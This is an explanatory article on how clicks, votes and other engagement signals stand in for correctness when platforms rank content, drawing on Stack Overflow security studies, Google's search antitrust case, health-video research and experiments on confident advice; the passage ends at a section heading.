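# Engagement metrics as a proxy for quality in content ranking, and how popular errors spread into code and AI output

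## What do clicks, views and votes measure, and why do platforms rank by them?

Search engines, social media feeds and question-and-answer sites decide what to show first partly by what users click, how long they watch and what they vote up. In 2010 the programmer Andreas Lundblad posted an answer on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, with a few lines of Java that turn a number of bytes into readable text such as "123.5 MB". The answer drew more than a thousand upvotes and hundreds of thousands of views, but the code had a bug. Lundblad explained in *The most copied StackOverflow snippet of all time is flawed!* (2019) that it shows the size of a 999,999-byte file as "1000.0 kB" instead of "1.0 MB".

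In June 2017 the page with this answer was also Google's first result for "human readable byte size java", according to *Usage and Attribution of Stack Overflow Code Snippets in GitHub Projects* (Baltes and Diehl, 2018). Baltes and Diehl also found that public Java code linked to this answer more often than to any other Java answer on the site. So a site that sorts by votes and a search engine that learns from clicks had both given the flawed code a prominent place, and neither system runs the code it ranks.

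Clicks, views, watch time, likes, replies and votes are engagement metrics, which are counts or predictions of what users do with an item. Platforms use them as a proxy for something that is hard to measure, often correctness. A claim is correct if it is true, and code is correct if it does what it should, including in cases the reader does not test. Quality is a broader and less precise term, which one researcher may use for the reliability of the source and another for whether readers felt they had spent their time well. Lundblad's answer had quality in the sense that it was useful to nearly everyone who found it, but it was incorrect.

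### Attention, approval, satisfaction and correctness

A "popular" item may have caught people's attention, won their approval or left them satisfied. These responses come from different people at different moments, with different information available to them.

| | Typical signals | Who gives them | What that person knows at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | clicks, views, watch time | anyone passing by | a title and a preview; for watch time, the part seen so far |
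| Approval | likes, upvotes, the asker's acceptance | readers with an account, or the asker | whether the item looks right, or worked in the case they tried |
| Satisfaction | survey answers, return visits | users who agree to answer, or who come back | how the experience felt afterwards |
| Correctness | tests, expert review, fact-checks | someone who sets out to check | whatever the check covers |

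Users click before they read a page, so a click records a guess that the page will help. Upvotes come from people who have at least had the chance to read. Stack Overflow used to require 15 reputation points to vote up and 125 to vote down, but it has since opened voting to all users through what it calls free votes (Stack Overflow, 2025). The old thresholds favoured people with some standing on the site, but voters could always approve of code without running it.

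The accepted answer, which the asker marks as having solved the problem, looks like stronger evidence because the asker has a real problem to try it on. But according to Stack Overflow's help page *What does it mean when an answer is "accepted"?*, acceptance means only that the answer worked for the asker personally, and the asker might not move the mark when a better answer arrives. Users disagree about how much acceptance should count. In a 2021 discussion on Stack Overflow's sister site for policy questions, one commenter argued that the asker is the person motivated to try a solution, while others often "upvote an answer that just looks convincing". Another thought the asker was the least qualified person to choose. They may both be right, because the asker can test the answer but often lacks expertise, while many voters have the expertise but no problem to test it on.

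Even a thousand careful voters would probably have missed the bug in Lundblad's snippet (a short piece of example code meant for reuse). The code prints the wrong text for sizes from 999,950 to 999,999 bytes, which is 50 of the 999,000 sizes in the kilobyte range, or about one in 20,000. If each voter had run it once on a size picked at random from that range, the chance that none of them would have seen the bug is about 95%. A thousand votes can therefore be good evidence that the code works on ordinary inputs but almost no evidence that it works on rare ones.

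Measures of satisfaction also miss errors that readers have not yet noticed. A reader who copies a wrong answer will, before meeting the case where it fails, rate the visit as time well spent and probably come back.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Taxonomy of User Signals* (2025) sorts user signals along four scales: from impulsive to deliberative, from effortless to onerous, from inferred to stated preference, and from ambiguous to clear. An upvote is a stated preference, but it takes almost no effort, and the institute classes it as ambiguous. Clicks, likes, watch time and comments are also ambiguous (people comment on things they like and on things they hate). So are follows, since some people follow accounts they dislike to keep an eye on them. Survey answers, user controls and long-term retention count as clear, meaning that they reliably capture what they are supposed to capture,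 in these cases what the user wants or values. None of the four scales concerns whether the content is true, so a platform could rank only by the clear signals and still know very little about correctness.

### How the signals enter a ranking

Stack Overflow has the simplest ranking system of the large platforms. Each answer's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes, and the site lists answers from the highest score down. Until September 2021, the accepted answer was pinned to the top whatever its score. Stack Overflow then removed the pin and made sorting strictly by score the default. The company offered the same change to the other sites in its network. A list in the discussion has 28 sites in favour, including those for mathematics and physics, and ten against, including those for code review and puzzles.

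Ranking answers by upvotes minus downvotes can put a more disputed answer first. An answer with 600 upvotes and 400 downvotes scores 200, while one with 190 upvotes and 10 downvotes scores 180. The first ranks higher, though 40% of its voters thought it bad, compared with 5% of the second's. Sorting methods based on the share of positive votes would reverse the order. Stack Overflow's *Alternate Sorting Orders* (2009) considered a method of this general kind, which can rank a lower-scoring item above a higher-scoring one, but raised the concern that it would confuse users, whereas everyone understands a score. It also noted that a downvote lowers the voter's reputation on Stack Overflow but carries no penalty on the discussion site Reddit, so downvotes were probably rarer on Stack Overflow. If so, the net score there mostly follows the number of upvotes, which grows with audience size as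 well as merit.

Google's use of clicks is much harder to see from outside, and the best public account comes from an antitrust case. In August 2024, the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that Google had unlawfully maintained a monopoly in search. Its September 2025 remedies decision, *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2025), describes several of Google's systems, largely from trial testimony. One of them is Navboost, which a witness called a "memorization system". It aggregates data on queries and the web results that people clicked, much like a giant table. Google trains it on 13 months of user data, an amount that Microsoft's search engine Bing would need more than 17 years to collect.

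Navboost's data is part of a larger log called Glue. For each search, Glue records the query, the user's location and type of device, the results and other features on the page, and what the user did there, such as clicking, hovering or staying. Google's interaction data also covers whether people click back from a page and how quickly. This is much better than counting clicks, because someone who returns after three seconds was probably disappointed. It helps less with a subtle error, because a programmer who copies the flawed byte formatter has no reason to return quickly to the results page.

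Clicks are only one of the signals Google uses to rank pages. The court described these signals as a pyramid, with raw counts near the bottom and a few "top-level" signals near the top that engineers build from many others. Two of the top-level signals measure a page's popularity and its quality. Quality here means something close to authoritativeness, and Google derives it largely from sources other than user data. A key input is PageRank, which scores a page by how many links point to it and how important the linking pages are. A link is a sort of vote by people who write web pages, so this kind of quality is not correctness either. The court could establish less about popularity. Two exhibits suggested that it draws on links and on visits through Google's Chrome browser, but the judge found the evidence too thin to order Google to share the signal.

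Another system, RankEmbed, learns from search logs and from scores that human raters give to results. The court found that it gives better results than earlier ranking models, especially on rare queries, while training on a hundredth of the data. Records of past clicks help little with rare queries because hardly anyone has searched for them before. More clicks are therefore not the only way to improve ranking.

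The court ordered Google to share the user data behind Glue and RankEmbed with qualified competitors, but not the models or signals built on that data. In October 2026, Google asked the appeals court to overturn the monopoly ruling, as MediaPost reported in *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The two sides have requested a hearing as early as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The appeal could change what Google must do, but it is less likely to change the description of Navboost, which rests on testimony from Google's own staff.

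A social media feed has no query to work from, so it predicts what each user will do with each post. In its general form the calculation is a weighted sum:

S = Σ wₖ pₖ = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

S is the score the system uses to rank a post for a particular user. Each k is an action, such as liking, replying to, sharing or hiding the post. The term pₖ is the predicted probability that the user will take action k on seeing the post (or a predicted amount, such as seconds of viewing), and wₖ is the weight the platform gives that action. The weight for hiding or reporting a post would be negative.

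A post's rank depends on the weights as much as on the predictions. For example, a user might have a 0.10 probability of liking a sound explanation and a 0.01 probability of replying to it, but a 0.04 probability of liking a wrong claim and a 0.05 probability of replying, perhaps to object. If a like and a reply both weigh 1, the sound explanation ranks higher, scoring 0.11 to the wrong claim's 0.09. If a reply weighs 10 and the user's behavior stays the same, the wrong claim ranks higher, scoring 0.54 to the sound explanation's 0.20.

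Meta, which owns Facebook, says it ranks posts from a user's friends, groups and followed pages by feeding thousands of signals into more than 100 prediction models and combining the predictions into a "relevance score". The predictions include how likely the user is to comment, to share, to spend time on the post, and to say in a survey that it was "worth your time". Meta does not disclose how it weights these predictions, but X, formerly Twitter, has published some of its own weights. Such a score accounts for correctness only if the platform adds a term for it. Meta does something similar. Its signals include whether an independent fact-checker has rated the post false or partly false, and its system shows posts lower down if it predicts that they are problematic. But the system can predict likes for any post, while fact-checkers' ratings exist only for posts they have reviewed.

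### Position bias

All three systems decide what people see and then learn from what people do with it. Users tend to click what the system places higher, whatever its merit, and this tendency is called position bias. A standard model splits the probability of a click into two factors:

P(click) = (probability that the user looks at that position) × (probability that a user who looks will click)

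Suppose 90% of users look at the first search result and 20% look at the fifth. Page A, in first place, is clicked by 30% of the users who look at it, and page B, in fifth place, by 60%. Out of 100 searches, A gets 27 clicks and B gets 12. A gets more than twice as many clicks even though B attracts twice the share of the users who look at it. Click counts therefore partly measure the earlier ranking, and a system that treats them as evidence of quality will reinforce that ranking.

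Engineers can correct for this by dividing each page's click rate by the probability that users look at its position, which here restores 30% for A and 60% for B. They can estimate those probabilities by randomly swapping results in a small share of searches and comparing the same page's click rate in different positions. The correction requires a record of what the user saw and in what order, so a log like Glue, which stores the results alongside the clicks, is more useful than a click count alone. Votes have the same bias, since a reader who stops at the top answer never votes on the sixth. Even a perfectly corrected click rate would measure only how much a page's title and preview appeal to people who have not yet read it.

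### Goodhart's law

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the better-known version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." People often cite Goodhart's law whenever a popular item turns out to be bad, which conflates two failures that need different fixes.

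Sometimes the proxy was only ever loosely related to correctness, which causes problems even when nobody games it. Suppose an answer's score is the sum of its merit and other factors, such as timing, placement and a friendly tone. If the two parts are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, an answer that scores 100 votes above average is expected to be only 50 votes above average in merit. Picking the highest scorers therefore selects for the other factors as well as for merit.

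In other cases, a metric tracked quality reasonably well until people started trying to raise it. The Knight-Georgetown Institute notes that creators ask followers to like a post because they believe it helps their ranking, and that retailers offer contest entries in return for reviews. A like given on request is weaker evidence of quality than an unprompted one. Meta evidently expects people to try to manipulate its signals, since it publishes less about those that detect problematic content, to guard against abuse.

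The pursuit of votes did not cause the error in Lundblad's snippet, although he writes that he was "chasing reputation on Stack Overflow" when he posted it, and he chose a compact formula with logarithms over a plain loop partly because it was neat. In a comment under his article, Lundblad says that the rounding error would also affect a simple loop, and at the time all 22 answers to the question had the same bug or a variation of it. Voters could not see the fault, and no reordering of the page would have put a correct answer on top. Better tests would have helped here, whereas people who solicit likes would probably pursue whatever signal the platform rewarded next.

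### The case for engagement signals

Platforms rank by engagement partly because of the volume of content. *Exploring Tradeoffs in Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms* (Arcamona, Bartolo and colleagues, 2023) puts the video then on YouTube at more than 17,000 years of continuous viewing. It also reports that before Instagram introduced a ranked feed, people missed 70% of the posts in their feeds, including almost half of those from close connections. Several of its authors work at Instagram and are defending their employer's practice, but the problems they describe with the alternatives are real. Few users answer surveys, so a platform has to extrapolate from those who do to people who seem similar, and it may judge similarity by the wrong traits. Human editors cannot easily cover everything, and they disagree about what deserves to rank highly. Clicks, by contrast, arrive within seconds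 and cost the platform almost nothing to collect.

Engagement is also informative, at least about relevance, meaning whether an item is what the user was looking for. The Google case offers unusually good evidence of this because companies with money at stake testified to it. DuckDuckGo's witness told the court that access to Google's interaction data would probably speed up its work by years, and the court had already found in 2024 that user data improves results at every stage of the search process. For much of what a feed ranks, such as a friend's holiday photographs, only relevance matters, and the user's behaviour is a sensible guide to it. Some evidence also suggests that ranking by engagement keeps users coming back.

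Arcamona and colleagues add that engagement is rarely the only input to rankings. Instagram excludes some sensationalist or misleading material from its recommendations even if it attracts a lot of engagement. They concede that heavy reliance on engagement entrenches whoever is already popular, favours short-term interests over what people would choose on reflection, and can lead people to consume and produce sensational or poor content.

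The argument is weakest for technical and factual material, where a right answer exists and a user's reaction may not reveal it. But checking takes a lot of work there too, as Lundblad found with a six-line function. His first repair fixed the error at 999,999 bytes but failed at 999,949,999,999,999,999 bytes, because floating-point arithmetic is not precise enough at that size. Negative numbers needed a further change. He said he would not copy even the final version into production code himself.

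## Are the most popular technical answers the correct ones?

Lundblad's byte formatter shows that a popular answer can be wrong, but not how often this happens or whether less popular answers are better. To find out, researchers have to check many answers against a standard that does not depend on votes, then compare the results with the answers' popularity. Checking is slow, so each study tends to cover one kind of error. Studies of Stack Overflow have mostly covered security flaws, because experts already have lists of practices to avoid.

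### Java security answers

In *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?* (2019), Chen, Fischer and colleagues compared secure and insecure Java answers posted from 2008 to 2017. They started with 25,855 snippets that seemed to use security functions, kept the 8,690 that had near-copies elsewhere on the site, and examined those by hand. They classed a snippet as insecure if it broke any rule on a list that forbids, for example, writing an encryption key directly into the code or using an RSA key shorter than 2,048 bits. A snippet was secure if it used a security function and broke none of the rules. One insecure snippet made the whole answer insecure. This gave 785 secure answers and 644 insecure ones. The remaining answers had nothing to do with security.

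A secure answer may deserve its low score, because secure code does not always solve the asker's problem. The largest group of near-identical secure snippets had 65 copies, all posted in reply to people who could not get their Android app to log in to Facebook. Most of the copies were relevant to the question but did not solve the problem, and askers accepted only 18 of them.

Overall, 45% of the answers were insecure, but the rate was 70% (355 of 505) for answers about SSL and TLS, the protocols that encrypt the connection between a program and a server. The program is supposed to check a certificate that proves the server's identity before it sends anything. If the check fails, the programmer sees an error, and many answers get rid of the error by switching off the check. The connection then works, but anyone who controls the network can impersonate the server. The largest group of insecure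 snippets had 32 copies of code like this, and askers accepted 13 of them. One answer warned readers not to use the code in production, six had a comment about the flaw, and the other 25 had no warning.

The insecure answers looked more popular. Their average score was 14, compared with 5 for the secure ones, and their pages had almost twice as many views. Accepted answers were just as likely to be insecure as answers overall (45%).

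### What the averages hide

A few answers on Stack Overflow get thousands of votes and most get hardly any, so a handful can determine an average. The gap between averages of 14 and 5 votes amounts to about 5,800 votes across the 644 insecure answers. Six answers with a thousand votes each could account for it.

Chen and colleagues also ran a test that uses only the order of the answers, so that an answer with a thousand votes counts for little more than one with fifty. They measured the size of each difference with a statistic called Cliff's delta:

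δ = P(a random insecure answer has more) − P(a random secure answer has more)

| | Mean, secure | Mean, insecure | p-value | Size of δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 5 | 14 | 0.97 | not reported |
| Views of the page | 18,713 | 36,508 | 0.0015 | 0.10 |
| Comments | 2 | 3 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Author's reputation | 18,654 | 14,678 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were really none. For scores it is 0.97, so there is no sign that a typical insecure answer outscores a typical secure one. The difference in views is probably real but small. If you picked one answer of each kind at random, the insecure one would have more views about 55% of the time. Chen and colleagues class an effect of this size as negligible, but for views and scores their abstract gives only the averages.

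Only the answers about generating random numbers look different. Insecure ones had an average score of 21, compared with 1 for secure ones, and the effects were large for both score (δ = 0.58) and views (δ = 0.74). But this category has only about 30 answers, so one or two heavily viewed pages could account for the difference.

Stack Overflow also counts views for the whole page, so a secure answer under a popular insecure one has the same view count. Answers to common questions also get more votes. If thousands of people want to get rid of a certificate error and the easiest fix is insecure, insecure answers will have high average views and votes even if readers never prefer them to a secure alternative. Chen and colleagues compared answers across different questions, but Stack Overflow ranks an answer only against others to the same question, so a fairer test of the ranking would compare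 secure and insecure answers on the same page.

An answer's age also matters, because older answers have had more time to collect votes and were more often insecure. Insecure answers outnumbered secure ones in 2008, 2009 and 2011, while secure answers made up 53–59% of the total in the other years. Some of the old answers were reasonable when people wrote them. Of the 17 insecure answers from 2008 and 2009, four used TLS 1.0, which Chen and colleagues say was not found to be broken until 2011 or 2012.

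Still, age explains only part of the problem. The age difference between secure and insecure answers was again negligible in size, and answers recommending the hash function MD5 peaked in 2014, two years after the Flame malware had exploited a weakness in MD5. *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) found that 58.4% of the obsolete answers studied were probably already obsolete when first posted. Even after someone had noticed that answers were obsolete, users updated only about a fifth of them.

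### Do authors with a high reputation make fewer mistakes?

Votes also add up to a reputation for each author, which readers can use as a guide. Stack Overflow calls users with at least 20,000 points "trusted", and Chen and colleagues found that 34% of trusted users' answers were insecure (71 of 208). They concluded that readers should not rely on reputation. That is fair as a warning, but their figures also imply that 47% of everyone else's answers were insecure, so a trusted author was a somewhat better bet. (They give a different count elsewhere, 26 of 72, which points the same way.)

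*A Study of C/C++ Code Weaknesses on Stack Overflow*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, was much larger and found a clearer pattern. The researchers scanned 646,716 snippets with Cppcheck, a program that looks for known types of mistake without running the code. It found weaknesses in about 2% of the answers, and 85 of the 100 warnings the researchers checked by hand were right. The median reputation of contributors was 5,358 points for code without weaknesses, 1,760 for code with one weakness and 376 for code with eight or more. The researchers counted only the points a user had before posting the code, so votes for the code itself cannot explain the difference.

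The votes on individual answers were much less useful. The median score was zero or one whether an answer had many weaknesses or few. The researchers report no significant correlation between score and number of weaknesses, although their p-value of 0.01 would normally count as significant. In a sample this large, even a trivial correlation can produce such a value. They also found that 73.4% of the weaknesses were in answers that the asker had not accepted. This favours accepted answers only if askers accept more than about 27% of all answers, because accepted answers contained the other 26.6% of the weaknesses.

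The finding about reputation has not held up well. *Stack Overflow Meets Replication* (Jallow and Bugiel, 2025) repeated six earlier security studies on newer data, including the one behind this finding, and four of the six gave significantly different results. In the new C/C++ data, reputation had an extremely small effect on the number of weaknesses. The original study also found that users who revised more code had a lower share of flawed code, but in the new data the number of revisions explained just 3.6% of the variation.

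Even that 3.6% is partly an artefact, because the analysis covers only the 12,845 users who had contributed at least one flawed piece of code. Among them, a user with one contribution must have a flaw rate of 100%, while a user with a thousand could have a rate as low as 0.1%. Active users would therefore look more careful even if everyone made mistakes equally often.

Jallow and Bugiel also repeated a study of Python answers that had found no relationship between an author's reputation and insecure code, and they found none either. So the measured security benefit of reputation ranges from none to modest, depending on the language and the year.

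Reputation may also protect an author from criticism. Researchers at University College Dublin and the University of Massachusetts Amherst studied 10,000 Reddit posts by 185 users and published the results in the *Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication*. According to a June 2026 ResponseSource press release, *High-status Reddit users go unchallenged when spreading misinformation*, users with high karma (Reddit's equivalent of reputation) were less likely to share misinformation. When users with low karma shared it, they got fewer upvotes and more negative reactions than they did for accurate posts. This did not happen to high-karma users, whose misinformation was associated with relatively more upvotes. The result is only a correlation, and with 185 users, a few individuals could have a large influence on it. If it holds more widely, upvotes are least reliable as a sign of accuracy when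 the author has a high reputation.

### Why results change as posts are edited

Stack Overflow lets users edit each other's answers, and a code snippet there receives 1.7 edits on average. Jallow and Bugiel describe a snippet posted in January 2013 with three weaknesses. It was still unchanged in December 2018, when the C/C++ researchers collected their data and correctly classed it as insecure and never repaired. By July 2020 someone had fixed two of the three weaknesses, so a study done after that would have counted the answer as improved.

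Edits also make votes harder to interpret, because an answer keeps its votes when its code changes. Its current score may therefore reflect votes on an earlier version that was more or less flawed. Of the flawed C/C++ snippets that users had revised, 33% ended up with fewer weaknesses than they started with and 15% ended up with more.

The largest change in Jallow and Bugiel's replications concerns DICOS, a tool other researchers built to find insecure C, C++ and Android answers. DICOS compares the first and latest versions of an answer and flags it if it finds at least two of three kinds of change: in security-sensitive functions, in the program's control flow, and in the surrounding text, such as a new mention of a vulnerability. Its creators reported a precision of 91%, meaning that 91% of the flagged answers they checked were insecure, but Jallow and Bugiel measured 11% on data from 2022.

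They attribute the fall to the way code on the site had evolved, which is plausible because the tool depends on edits, and the more users edit for other reasons, the more false alarms it will raise. But the tool itself may be part of the cause. The released version had bugs they had to fix, and when they ran it on data from the same release its creators had used, it flagged 26,550 answers instead of the reported 12,458.

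In the replication, DICOS flagged 7.72% of accepted answers as insecure, compared with 6.61% of the others, which reverses the original result of 1.67% and 1.99%. But only about 11% of its flags were correct. If that precision applied equally to both groups, the true rates would be closer to 0.8% and 0.7%. Accepted answers may also attract more edits because more people read them, and DICOS bases its flags on edits. The gap is therefore very weak evidence that askers prefer insecure code.

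The C/C++ replication has a similar complication. The number of flawed snippets rose from 11,748 to 30,254, while the number of snippets long enough to study grew by only 30%. But some of the increase probably comes from changes in method. Jallow and Bugiel used a newer version of Cppcheck and, because the original software was no longer available, had to drop a step that filtered out text in other languages.

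Java security answers, by contrast, hardly changed. Jallow and Bugiel traced 2,370 snippets that an earlier team had labelled in 2016 using the criteria that Chen and colleagues later adopted. By 2023, edits had changed the security label of only nine. In a second set of 16,343 snippets from 2018, edits changed eight labels over five years. Jallow and Bugiel suggest that few users have the expertise to spot and fix this kind of error. Most of the answers that Chen and colleagues labelled insecure are therefore probably still insecure, although nobody has repeated their comparison.

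### What search engines put first

Many programmers find answers through a search engine, so they see its ranking before they see any votes. *The enshittification of online search?* (2025) compares how Google, Bing and Apple's built-in search handled 1,467 Python questions, which were taken from Google's autocomplete suggestions and searched in October 2023. The researchers recorded how many tracking services the first result used and how high the first Stack Overflow page appeared. The Stack Overflow page's average position was 1.9 on Bing, 2.8 on Google and 3.6 on Apple, and the researchers concluded that Bing gave the best coding advice.

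The researchers did not check whether any of the advice was correct. They assumed that Stack Overflow tends to give the best answers, and partly justified this by the fact that Bing often shows Stack Overflow code directly in its results. A search engine therefore scores lower for putting the official Python documentation first, and Apple put that site first more often than any other. Apple also shows only three results, so the researchers assigned position 4 whenever Stack Overflow was missing. The comparison shows where each company sends programmers, but not whether higher-ranked results contain better code. Work that did check code put the chance of finding insecure code in Google's top three results at 22.8%.

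### Popularity and expert ratings of health videos

Medical researchers have made the same kind of comparison for health videos, usually one illness at a time. They ask experts to rate a sample of videos, typically on standard scales, and compare the ratings with views or likes. DISCERN covers the quality of information about treatments, the JAMA criteria cover things like named authors and sources, and the Global Quality Score is a single rating from 1 to 5. These scales mostly measure how thorough a video is and how open it is about its sources, so a video could score well and still make a false claim.

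Popularity is usually only weakly related to quality. For YouTube videos about a type of laser eye surgery, *Assessing the accuracy and usefulness of YouTube videos* reports that views had correlations of 0.14 with DISCERN, 0.02 with JAMA and 0.26 with the Global Quality Score. Only the last was statistically significant, and a correlation of 0.26 accounts for about 7% of the variation. For Chinese short videos about a spinal condition, *Stratified and combined analysis of the quality of lumbar spinal stenosis–related videos* reports correlations of 0.06 to 0.10 between likes and the three scales. Video length correlated more strongly with quality, at 0.34 to 0.42.

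Some studies do find that more reliable content gets more engagement. *Educational performance of TikTok short videos for age related macular degeneration* reports substantial positive correlations, from 0.48 to 0.54, between reliability and likes, comments, favourites and shares. But when researchers pool different platforms, they can find a correlation that doesn't hold within each one. In *Evaluating the quality and reliability of Kawasaki disease–related content*, which covers videos about a childhood illness, higher JAMA scores went with more likes overall, but not within TikTok or within Bilibili, another Chinese video site. This can happen if one platform has both better-sourced videos and larger audiences.

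Some researchers have rated the claims themselves, which comes closer to measuring correctness. In *Insufficient Quality of Mental Health Information on German-Speaking TikTok*, raters judged 19% of 177 videos to be correct and 33% incorrect, and classed the rest as overgeneralised or personal experience. These ratings were not significantly related to views or likes.

In two YouTube studies of skin conditions, misleading videos had more total views than useful ones, but the gap was smaller per video. In *The Absence of Evidence is Evidence of Non-Sense*, misleading videos about psoriasis had 3.6 times as many total views as useful ones, but there were about twice as many of them, so the ratio per video was about 1.8. For eczema, according to *Fiction, Falsehoods, and Few Facts*, the total was 1.6 times as high, but the averages per video were nearly level, at about 18,000 views for misleading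 videos and 16,500 for useful ones. Both comparisons leave out pharmaceutical advertisements, which had around 80% of all the views. The totals matter for public health because they reflect how much misleading material people watch, but they don't show that viewers prefer it when they have a choice.

### No information or the wrong direction?

When people say that popularity is a bad guide to correctness, they might mean that the two are unrelated or that wrong answers tend to be more popular. Suppose 45% of a set of answers are insecure, as in Chen and colleagues' sample. If popularity is unrelated to security, about 45% of the most popular answers will be insecure too, and readers might as well ignore the votes. If insecure answers tend to be more popular, the share will be higher than 45%, and readers would do better to choose answers with fewer votes.

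For Java security, the data mostly support the first claim. Accepted answers were insecure exactly as often as answers in general, and scores did not differ between secure and insecure answers once a few very popular answers no longer dominated the result. The test was sensitive enough to detect a negligible difference in the number of comments, so any tendency for insecure answers to score higher is probably tiny. Insecure answers had slightly more views, though views are counted for whole pages, not individual answers. The only large effect favouring insecure answers comes from the 30 or so answers about random numbers.

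The C/C++ data also suggest that scores are almost unrelated to weaknesses, though authors with higher reputations may produce slightly fewer of them. Among health videos, popularity mostly has little or no relationship to quality. The exceptions are macular degeneration, where more popular videos are clearly better, and possibly psoriasis, where they may be worse. On Reddit, whether more popular posts are better or worse seems to depend on who is posting.

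All the programming studies look for flaws that a user is unlikely to notice when the code runs. Votes are probably a better guide to obvious failures than to these flaws. The C/C++ researchers discarded 129,395 warnings about syntax errors, most of which came from snippets that were never meant to be complete, so their results do not show whether voters mark down code that does not run.

When most of the available answers are wrong, readers who pick a popular one are likely to get a wrong answer even if popularity is unrelated to correctness. For example, 70% of the answers about SSL or TLS are insecure, so a popular one is likely to be insecure, and choosing a less popular one would not improve the odds much.

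## Why do readers reward confident and narrow answers?

Voters on Stack Overflow can see whether code runs, whether it gets rid of the error in the question and whether the explanation is easy to follow. They usually can't see whether the code is safe, as the answers that switch off certificate checks show, so their votes mostly reflect what is easy to test.

This could favour narrow answers, which fit one case and leave out the conditions under which they fail. A narrow answer passes the test most voters run, and it is shorter and sounds more confident than one with a list of exceptions. A wrong narrow answer wins only if most voters miss the error and prefer that answer to the careful one, and the voters who see the error are too few to outweigh them. Experiments support parts of this argument, but none of the studies below tests all of it.

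### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose 100 people read two answers to the same question. One is correct but full of conditions, and it gets 30 upvotes and no downvotes. The other is short, confident and wrong. Ten readers spot the error and downvote the answer, but half of the other 90 upvote it because it worked when they tried it. The short answer scores 45 − 10 = 35 and ranks first.

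If k of the 100 readers can spot the error, the short answer's score is:

(100 − k)/2 − k = 50 − 1.5k

The wrong answer's score drops below 30 once k reaches 14, so four additional informed readers are enough to reverse the ranking. This assumes that informed readers downvote the wrong answer, which lowers their own reputation on Stack Overflow. If they leave without downvoting, the wrong answer scores (100 − k)/2, and the correct answer overtakes it only when more than 40 readers can spot the error.

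| Readers who can spot the error | Wrong answer, if they downvote | Wrong answer, if they don't vote | Careful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| 10 | 35 | 45 | 30 |
| 14 | 29 | 43 | 30 |
| 20 | 20 | 40 | 30 |
| 42 | −13 | 29 | 30 |

If informed readers also upvote the careful answer, the ranking flips only slightly sooner. Suppose its 30 upvotes come from all ten informed readers and 20 of the other 90, and that these rates stay the same as k grows. The ranking then flips at 13 informed readers instead of 14.

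The result depends much more on how uninformed readers feel about the two answers. If the wrong answer also got only 30 upvotes, a single downvote would put it behind. In Chen and colleagues' Java data, secure and insecure answers had similar scores, which suggests that voters had no strong preference for the insecure ones and that few voters spotted the flaws. Voters who did spot them could also have offset a preference for the insecure answers. Most copies of the most common insecure snippet had no warning, which also suggests that few people spotted the problem.

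### Does confidence win people over?

*Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004) reports three experiments in which college students evaluated two fictional financial advisers, who estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. One adviser's estimates were reasonable and the other's were overconfident. Both got the direction right equally often, but two thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident one, according to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001). Price and Stone attribute this preference to a "confidence heuristic", the assumption that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often.

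Overconfidence also helped advisers sell their advice to customers in the experiments in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (Radzevick and Moore, 2011). Competition with other advisers made them even more overconfident. A page of answers to one question looks more like the competitive version of the experiments, since several authors want the same reader's vote.

Confidence can backfire, though, if people find out that the advice was wrong. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) asked 184 people to guess strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. Each participant got advice from a fictional adviser who was either about 95% sure or about 30% sure. For the first five photographs, the adviser was either right every time or wrong every time, by roughly 20 to 40 pounds, and participants learned the true weight after each guess. They later rated the adviser's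 credibility from 1 to 5. Wrong advisers scored 2.23 if they had been confident and 2.84 if they had been modest. Among accurate advisers, the confident ones scored higher, at 4.00 against 3.67.

The second experiment, with 377 people, varied how easily participants could learn whether the adviser was right. Some got this information free, some never got it, and some could buy it for one lottery ticket per photograph, half the most they could win on each. Sah and colleagues measured influence by how far people moved from their first guess towards the advice, with 100% meaning they adopted it completely.

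| Information on the adviser's accuracy | Average move towards a confident adviser | Average move towards a modest adviser | Did accurate advisers have more influence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 72% | 63% (difference not significant) | Yes, 82% against 53% |
| For a price | 77% | 54% | No significant difference |
| None | 93% | 60% | No |

People also checked confident advisers less. When participants had to give up a ticket to get the information, 53% of those with a modest adviser did so at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. The confident advisers in this experiment were wrong just as often as the modest ones, so participants had no good reason to check them less.

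Readers of a question-and-answer site can easily check whether code runs, but finding a rare bug or a security flaw is much harder. If voters behave like the people in this experiment, a confident tone will help an answer most when its errors are hard to notice, and little when its code plainly fails. This is an inference from a different setting, in which the participants, mostly students, guessed weights for a chance at a $100 prize and judged one adviser at a time instead of voting on competing answers.

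The two sets of results also conflict, because Price and Stone's students learned how the stocks performed and still preferred the overconfident adviser. Sah and colleagues offer several explanations. The students apparently had no money at stake, so they may have paid less attention. The gap in confidence was also much smaller, with the overconfident adviser adding 15 percentage points and saying 80%, for example, when the other said 65%. And since both advisers always predicted the same direction and were right on 18 of 24 stocks, the overconfident one came closer to the outcome 18 times. A student who judged each prediction separately could reasonably have been impressed. Mild overconfidence may therefore be safer for an adviser than extreme overconfidence, which is easier to catch.

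Leong (2017) found that participants kept betting on advisers more than the advisers' records justified, despite repeated feedback, unless they had started with realistic expectations. But *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* found that reflective thinkers saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. Advisers could also seem more expert by being surer of some predictions than of others, even if this lowered their average confidence. An experienced programmer might likewise take "this works, but I'm not sure about Windows" as a sign that the author knows the answer's limits.

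### Certainty, uncertainty and clickbait on social media

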